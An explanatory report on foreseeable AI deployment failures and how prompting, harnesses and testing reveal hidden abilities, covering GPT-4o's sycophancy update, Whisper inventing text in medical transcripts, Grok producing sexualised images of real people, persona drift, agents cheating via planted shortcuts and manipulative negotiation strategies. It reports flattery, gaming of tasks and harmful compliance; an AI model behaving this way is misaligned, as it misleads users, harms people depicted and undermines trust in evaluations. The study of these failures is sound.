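Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is more dangerous in personal advice than in most office work. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner cannot test the advice the way they could test a spreadsheet formula, and they may badly want to hear a particular answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests many small post-training changes separately and then combines them into an update. The changes in this update involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

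One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer in several ways, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, so the result depends on the weight given to each score. A modest change in the weights can reverse the outcome. Suppose, as an invented example, that a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for approval, the frank answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.4, and training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made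 the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that memory does so in general.

The update passed OpenAI's review. Its results on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality were generally good. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other people's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for sycophancy.

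OpenAI had good figures for the update and released it despite a few people's unease. It gave the A/B result too much weight. If people tend to prefer a model that agrees with them, a test of which model they prefer will favour the sycophantic one, and adding more users to the trial will make that misleading result look more certain without correcting it.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much reliance on short-term feedback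 and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

In a fuller explanation a few days later, OpenAI said that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not treated as a primary focus. This only partly explains why the company had not tested for sycophancy, because the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

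### How common such use is

Estimates of how often people bring personal matters to a chatbot depend heavily on what the researchers count. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied ChatGPT messages in 2025, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises two of their findings. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent of messages, and games or role-play 0.4 per cent. The summary cites these figures to call it a myth that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion, although 1.9 per cent of 2.5 billion daily messages is nearly 50 million. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which covers the same research, gives 11 per cent for "expressing", a looser category that includes personal reflection, exploration and play.

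Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often people ask what they themselves should do. It started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 6 per cent of these, people sought personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27 per cent of the guidance conversations, careers 26, relationships 12 and personal finance 11. Some people told Claude they were asking it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

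Advice probably makes up a growing share of use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of the total and had risen steadily in all four countries. That category is much wider than advice, since it includes translation and creative writing, but health and wellness was prominent in every country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that self-expression became much more visible in 2025. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people still mostly treat the chatbot as an adviser or assistant, but increasingly also as a social partner. Only 13.7 per cent of this companion use took place outside the voice interface, so a developer who tests companionship in text alone would miss most of it.

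Anthropic also used an automated grader to look for sycophancy in Claude's real conversations. The grader found it in 9 per cent of conversations seeking guidance, 25 per cent of those seeking guidance about relationships and 38 per cent of those seeking guidance about spirituality. Only 6 per cent of all conversations sought guidance, so sycophantic guidance occurred in roughly one conversation in 185. A tester who read 100 random conversations would probably have seen none, while one who read 100 seeking guidance about relationships would have seen about 25. The grader was itself a Claude model and could misclassify conversations, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset by hand, so the differences between subjects are more reliable than the exact rates.

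### Long conversations

The Australian study found that conversations about health, relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than tasks such as translation. This is a problem because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly direct people to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period. Bing had shown a related weakness two years earlier, when its tone deteriorated in long sessions.

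Pressure from the user may be part of the reason. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent for other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the guidance conversations where people pushed back and in 9 per cent of the others. Anthropic's explanation is that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic, and given only one side of a story, finds it harder to stay neutral under pressure. The figures fit this explanation but are only a correlation. People who argue may also have more one-sided stories, and a longer exchange contains more replies that could be graded as sycophantic.

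Anthropic then built a harder test from this material. It took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button, and gave the first part to a newer model as though it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it difficult for them to change course. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had trained on invented relationship scenarios that imitated the ways people push back, showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. It was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much the new scenarios contributed.

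### Transcription in clinics

Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, writes a transcript one token at a time, much as a chatbot writes an answer. During a long pause or a burst of noise, it sometimes adds words that nobody spoke. These errors are a nuisance in the subtitles of a holiday video, but an invented symptom or drug in a medical record can affect a patient's treatment.

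In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues measured how often Whisper's transcripts contain invented text. They ran the model on about 13,000 short recordings, many of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often makes speakers pause. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38 per cent of these inventions were explicitly harmful, for instance because they added violence or made up facts about somebody.

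If a medical appointment contained 60 stretches of speech like those recordings, each with a 1 per cent chance of an invention, and errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99^60, or 45 per cent. Doctors and patients may pause less than the speakers in the study, so the true figure could be well below this.

Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, and the 1 per cent rate may not apply to its version. But the tool deleted the recordings for data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could not check it against the audio.

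OpenAI warned in its documentation for Whisper that transcripts could include text nobody had spoken, and it advised against using the model in high-risk settings. But because OpenAI had published the model's parameters, it could not stop other companies from using Whisper in those settings.

More recent products usually have a language model turn the transcript into a clinical note, which can introduce further errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences of such notes. They found invented content in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and classed 44 per cent of the inventions as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The study tested note-writing, not speech recognition, so it does not show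 whether transcription has improved.

### Undressing real people with Grok

Programs that digitally undress people in photographs had existed for years, mostly on obscure websites and Telegram channels, and usually took some effort or money to use. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made this free and public. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's account there to alter a picture that somebody else has posted. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to alter photographs of women in the same way multiplied.

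In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok in the nine days from 31 December, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the posts, about 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, 65 per cent of the total. Its count included men and children, and it classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire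 in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. This suggests that about 43 per cent of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the Times figure.

The most widely repeated number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an extrapolation from 101 images in the Center's sample. Because of sampling error, the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center judged every child's age correctly. Some later accounts describe all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, which is a narrower legal category than the Center's definition of a sexualised image.

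X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. The restrictions did not at first cover Grok's separate app and website. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a later test in which reporters gave Grok 43 prompts, without asking for full nudity, and it returned sexualised pictures for 29 of them. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on the platform.

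Users could get Grok to edit photos of people into revealing outfits simply by asking, although Musk's defence was that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes do "something unexpected", which the company then fixes. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes users typing "hey @grok put her in a bikini". In ten minutes on 2 January, its reporters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. They found that Grok had complied fully with at least 21 requests for very revealing outfits and partly with seven more.

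Outsiders had also predicted the result. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a letter that 14 other organisations signed in August, concerned a "Spicy" setting that could turn AI-generated pictures into nude videos. The setting did not yet work on real photographs that users uploaded, but the letter warned that lifting this limit was "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment" and would release a "torrent" of deepfakes. The prediction was accurate except that the deepfakes were still images, not videos. One of the signatories told Reuters that "we warned" of this, and other experts said that the company had ignored warnings. The letter shows that the danger was foreseeable, but it was sent to American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, so it is weaker evidence that xAI's management had read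 about the danger.

The evidence from inside the two companies is more damaging. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, Washington Post) draws on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some of them anonymous. Two sources said safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked with Grok's image generator said they had often seen requests to "undress" someone since spring 2025, and estimated that the generator complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June 2025, a post on X about such edits drew more than 27 million views.

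Siddiqui and colleagues also explain why nobody stopped the undressing. xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. X caught child abuse images chiefly by comparing them with a database of known ones, a method that cannot recognise new AI-generated images. The company had also been loosening its rules on sexual material to attract users. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 per cent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. On this evidence, the undressing was foreseen but not prevented. Only its volume may have been unexpected, since adding an easy public button for an existing ability raised the number of images about fourteenfold within days.

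### The EU ban

European negotiators agreed in May 2026 to ban such systems. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to the outrage over Grok. Regulation 2026/1744 added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and took effect on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December.

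*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of a ban on selling, putting into service or using AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

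The EU ban on "nudify" apps also applies to general image editors and other systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against nudification, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of measures a provider might need. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it planned its product for something else, because the law requires it to expect this misuse.

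The ban's effect is uncertain. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and a court might decide that such pictures do not show "intimate parts". Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU as the ban came into force, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed a new rule. The Digital Services Act already obliges very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports. None mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a closely related system, so the reports should have covered it. The European Commission opened an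 investigation in January 2026, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the result in December.

### Whether developers could have foreseen these uses

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that "we can't predict every issue" and that real use helps it find problems. This is right for a new kind of product. In 2020 the public had never had a general text model, so there were no records of how people would use one, and OpenAI could hardly have listed GPT-3's applications in advance.

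A company whose product is already in use has much more evidence of how people use it. OpenAI took about a year to notice that people had begun asking for personal advice, although the conversations were passing through its own systems all that time. Anthropic's study shows that a developer can count such uses with automated tools that protect users' privacy, and then write tests for the riskiest ones. The study appeared a year after the GPT-4o update, so it does not prove that OpenAI could have done the same as easily in early 2025. A count of conversations would have given OpenAI a reason to test for sycophancy before releasing the update, though it would not have shown that this combination of rewards would make the model sycophantic.

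OpenAI knew that Whisper invented text but could not see who was using the model. The companies selling it to hospitals knew who was using it and had access to OpenAI's warning, so they were more responsible than OpenAI for testing it on medical recordings.

A large company receives many warnings, some of them vague or wrong, and afterwards people quote the ones that came true. It is therefore fair not to blame a developer for every prediction it failed to act on. xAI has less of an excuse, because the predictions about Grok named the product and the misuse, and anyone with a few photographs could have checked them in minutes.

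## Prompting methods that bring out untested abilities and tendencies

People can get new behaviour out of a model by wording the same request differently. The model predicts each token from everything in its context, including the exact wording of the request, so two wordings that mean the same to a person may produce different answers.

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or light further training to get a model to show an ability or tendency it already has. A tester measures the share of a set of problems that the model solves with one method. Users can eventually reach the share it solves with the best possible method, which may be one that nobody has thought of yet. The difference between the two shares is the elicitation gap. It cannot be negative, because the tester's method is one of the possible methods. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, unless luck or leaked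 answers inflated it.

OpenAI's first tests of GPT-3 underestimated its ability to translate. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) reran the French-to-English test on a version with 13 billion parameters. Without any solved examples, OpenAI's prompt scored 18.7 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. When Reynolds and McDonell put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, the score rose to 33.3, higher than the 27.9 that OpenAI's format achieved with ten solved examples. With the original prompt, GPT-3 had often not attempted a translation but added another French sentence, which is a plausible way to continue French text.

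### "Let's think step by step"

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A model does a limited amount of computing for each token, so if it has to give the answer first, it must reach it in a single pass. Writing out the steps lets the model use each one as input for the next.

Users found this out before researchers measured it. In 2020 some were using AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, to access GPT-3. One posted dialogues on Twitter that led the model through mathematics problems step by step. Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, got it to add up a list of numbers by repeatedly splitting off the first item. One copy of the model returned that item and another kept the running total. The method was slow and worked less well on larger sums. A reader who pasted in the opening question got a useless reply, and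 Robertson answered that the reader had probably given up too quickly. A tester who tried the question once and got that reply would have recorded that GPT-3 could not do the task.

Reynolds and McDonell replaced the human guide with a general sentence inviting the model to split the problem into steps. Their evidence was a few demonstrations, one of which failed. When asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x × x, GPT-3 correctly worked out that f(3) is 9 but gave 27 as the final answer instead of 81.

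In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) systematically measured how examples with written-out working affect a model's answers. Each prompt put eight solved problems before a new question, as was common at the time, but also showed the working for each solution. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. After examples with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the method raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent.

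Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out reasoning steps before the answer helped. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it did about as well as when it answered directly, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the improvement. Writing the steps after the answer did not help either, which suggests that the model was using them to reach the answer. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

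Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were not essential. They started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write its reasoning, and then asked for the final answer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for wordings that made correct reasoning more likely. The search found a better, longer sentence that also mentioned making sure of the answer.

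The scores below are all for the same version of GPT-3 on two arithmetic tests, GSM8K and the easier MultiArith. The last wording and its scores come from *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, and the other results come from Kojima and colleagues.

| Prompting method | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
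| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| The wording found by automatic search | 82.0 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0 | 48.7 |

In 2021, a careful tester would have used eight examples with answers only, and would have reported that this model could solve about one GSM8K problem in six, when it could actually solve nearly half. This version had extra training to follow instructions, so the table does not show that the original GPT-3 of 2020 could have done as well. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, however, "Let's think step by step" lowered the score from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

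### How developers built the method into their models

Once developers knew that written steps helped, they trained models to produce them without being asked. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces the idea from Galactica, a 2022 science model with a marked section for working, to OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. The o1-preview model spends time reasoning before it responds, and DeepSeek-R1 was rewarded in training for putting its thinking between special markers. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that newer models consistently write out steps when given a mathematics problem with no other instructions, and that it is unclear whether models specialised in reasoning still benefit from being asked to.

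Asking a model to reason step by step now often adds little accuracy, but the measured gain depends on the comparison. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 398 competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode switched off. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over asking for the answer alone, but the model often wrote out its working even when told not to. When the researchers prevented this by beginning the answer for the model and cutting it off after at most 16 more tokens, the gain from step-by-step reasoning was 16.0 points.

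They explain most of the difference with arithmetic. Let w be the share of "answer only" replies that run past 16 tokens. If these long replies are about as accurate as step-by-step ones, and the short replies about as accurate as forced ones, the measured gain from asking for steps should be 1 − w times the full gain of step-by-step replies over forced ones. For Qwen4-Max, w was 0.79, which gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they observed. Reasoning in writing still helps the model considerably, but users no longer have to know to ask for it, so training has closed most of the elicitation gap for this method.

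An ordinary prompt can also suppress the habit of reasoning. Ariel and colleagues showed 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) five example problems with answers but no working. On GSM8K, the share of long replies fell from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent, and average accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When they forced short replies both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples taught the models something useful about the task but also stopped them from reasoning, which lowered accuracy by more than the useful information raised it.

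### What tools and harnesses add

Prompting is only one way to improve a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) also covers tools, harnesses, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare these enhancements, it estimates how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If an enhanced model trained with computing power C performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

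For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated the equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting at more than 9-fold on many benchmarks, and from one agent harness at more than 10-fold on a programming test. Most of the enhancements they reviewed gave gains above 5-fold, while the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These were rough estimates from other people's experiments, and each applied to particular tasks, so a calculator's gain on arithmetic would not carry over to poetry.

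More recent studies that run the same model in different harnesses disagree about how much the harness matters. The largest gaps appear in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which cites results from an agent leaderboard called HAL. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent with SWE-agent, a harness for software tasks, and 34 per cent with a general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and for o4-mini the difference was nearly 48 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 simulated customer service tasks varied by up to 0.267, on a scale from 0 to 1, between four harnesses. That is a difference of four tasks, and chance alone could account for about two.

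Other measurements found that the choice of harness had little effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. For two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the only significant difference between any two harnesses was 1.7 points. The third, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one harness than in the others. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variance in success, compared with 2.7 per cent for models and 0.3 per cent for harnesses. The harness had a larger effect on token use, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 kept the same ranking in all three harness settings. Their best results out of three attempts hardly changed, but some averages did, so the harness seems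 to have mainly affected how reliably the models reached their best results.

One explanation for the disagreement is that newer models depend less on the harness, the software around them. In results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent of coding tasks, depending on the harness. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and part of that may come from the difference between the two versions. The effect also varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently models rank across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research results, but only 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark, though that figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. The evidence suggests that a good current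 harness leaves little ability hidden in standard coding tests, but there is less reason for confidence about web browsing or kinds of work for which nobody has built a good harness yet.

### Small changes in wording and format

A test result sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not on its tendencies, such as flattery or cheating. A model that cheats in a test is capable of cheating, but it may cheat more or less often in use than it did with the test prompts. So it matters a great deal how much seemingly irrelevant changes to the prompt affect that rate.

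Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's measured abilities. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which reordering the examples in a prompt raised GPT-3's score on a test from 54.3 per cent, near chance, to 93.4 per cent. Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, and accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions rose from 12.7 to 54.3 per cent. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the model was probably not answering yes or no when it scored 12.7 per cent.

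The problem persists in newer models. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes in prompting and scoring produced very different results for the same model. Ariel and colleagues found that rewording the sentence that asked for a final answer changed which model gained more from chain-of-thought prompting in 13 per cent of model pairs on GSM8K.

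It is also hard to guess which changes to a prompt will matter. Knowledge at Wharton describes tests in which six models were told to act as world-class experts, as many guides recommend. This did not consistently improve their answers to graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, and sometimes made them worse.

There is less evidence about tendencies. As mentioned earlier, changing the response format alone has shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The harness may matter less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could raise their scores on machine-learning tasks by using planted shortcuts instead of doing the work properly. When the researchers moved each model from its own harness to a shared one, the share of runs with cheating rose from 50.9 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1 to 67.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither change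 was statistically significant, but with only about 100 comparisons per model, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

### How a model's character drifts

Post-training gives a model a default character, usually a helpful and even-tempered assistant, but the model can also imitate many other characters from its pre-training. Over a long conversation it may move away from the default without anyone asking it to, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, famously did. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which two copies of LLaMA-2-70B talked to each other and drifted significantly from their assigned characters within eight rounds. Li and colleagues attributed this to the model giving less and less weight to its system prompt as the conversation grows.

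Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift from the default character inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average across all roles from the average when the model answered without a role. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

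Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of subject. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three tested models did this, whichever of the three AI models played the user, and none of the users was trying to break the safeguards.

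The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Drift therefore depends on what the user writes, not only on length. A few messages that press the model about its inner life, or reveal the user's distress, can move it a long way, while a long conversation about a spreadsheet may be harmless. Long personal conversations probably matter because they give people more chances to write such messages. Testers who run longer conversations but discuss only office work would miss most of the effect.

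A model that has left its default character is more likely to be dangerous, though not necessarily so. Lu and colleagues opened conversations with various roles and followed each with harmful questions. The further the model's first reply was from the default assistant character, the more often it answered the next question harmfully (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). In separate case studies, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. Llama, talking to a simulated user in distress, eventually endorsed a wish to leave the world behind.

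Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call activation capping. Let h be the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal activity at some layer, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ the lowest position they allow. The position of h along the axis is the product ⟨h, v⟩, and at each token they replace h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If τ is 5 and the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the model has drifted to 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the model back to 5. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering the models' overall performance on four benchmarks. It also prevented the worst replies in replays of the case studies.

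This is good evidence that drift contributes to the harmful replies, because limiting drift made them rarer. It is less certain how much commercial chatbots drift. The three models were not among the most capable and did not use reasoning, and simulated users may differ from people in distress. But OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests that the problem is not confined to small open models.

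### Strategies that testers would not think of

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, tested tricks that most people would find absurd, whereas red-teamers usually try tricks that might work on a person. In the test, two AI agents negotiated over coffee beans. The seller had ten beans, each worth $4 to it, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 per bean benefited both, and either could walk away, so a seller that accepted less than $4 had made a plain mistake.

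When researchers asked language models to invent manipulative tactics, the models produced the standard ones from negotiation textbooks. So the researchers gave a model 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to trade, and had it turn each article into about 12 bargaining strategies, roughly 30,000 in all. The results included invented rules, imaginary emergencies and far-fetched technical excuses. GPT-5 then played the buyer and used these strategies against several sellers.

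When GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times without any strategies, neither side ever made a loss. Against the whimsical strategies, GPT-5 as the seller made a loss in 0.5 per cent of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2 per cent and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5's increase is unlikely to be luck, because if its true rate without strategies were also 0.5 per cent, the chance of no losses in 1,000 negotiations would be 0.995^1,000, or less than 1 per cent. For an agent that manages someone's bank account, a loss in one transaction out of 200 would be a serious fault.

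Huang and colleagues suggest that every stage of making a model safe has the same blind spot. The training texts reflect what deceives people, human raters judge what counts as a threat, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. In their account, a model learns to resist familiar pressure tactics, but its training to be helpful leads it to go along with bizarre ones. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers report that models held firm against familiar tactics but give no loss rate for them, and the comparison with 1,000 ordinary negotiations does not separate the effect of a strange strategy from the effect of giving the buyer any strategy at all. A fairer test would compare thousands of conventional strategies with the same number of whimsical ones.

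### How far careful elicitation closes the gap

Developers can reply that these examples mostly show poor testing, and that evaluators now know better. This reply has some merit, because evaluators can try a model with many prompts, in several harnesses and with several attempts at each task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to judge the model itself, and Ariel and colleagues drew 24 prompt templates at random for each condition. Software can search for better wordings, as it did in 2022, or generate thousands of strange strategies. Evaluators can also weaken a model's refusals, as OpenAI did for the cybersecurity evaluation described earlier, so that they do not mistake unwillingness for inability.

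Work on elicitation seems to bring diminishing returns, at least on established tests. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised scores on GSM8K by 30 points, and an automatic search for a better sentence added only 2.3 more. Developers have since trained models to reason without being asked, and several good coding harnesses now give similar results. It is reasonable to claim that careful elicitation closes most of the gap for abilities that researchers have studied for years.

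Evaluators cannot rule out a better prompt, however many they try. If an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 0.3 per cent of the collection would beat the best of them. The calculation does not limit how much better those few prompts might be, and it does not cover prompts outside the collection. For example, a sample of the question formats used in 2020 would not have included a request for step-by-step reasoning. Users also have an advantage over evaluators, because once one user finds a better method, the rest can copy it.

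Tendencies are even harder to test for than abilities, because an evaluator looking for an ability knows what success would be, whereas bad behaviour can take forms that nobody is checking for. A prompt that a search has tuned to produce misbehaviour may also be so contrived that no user would write it, in which case the result exaggerates the risk in ordinary use.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" to allow for the remaining gap. A developer would introduce protective measures before a model's tested abilities reached the level considered dangerous, leaving room for improvements that users might discover later. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be. Based on the recent comparisons of coding harnesses, it might be a few percentage points, but based on the step-by-step result of 2022, it would have needed to be at least 30.

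## How groups of agents produce behaviour that no single agent shows

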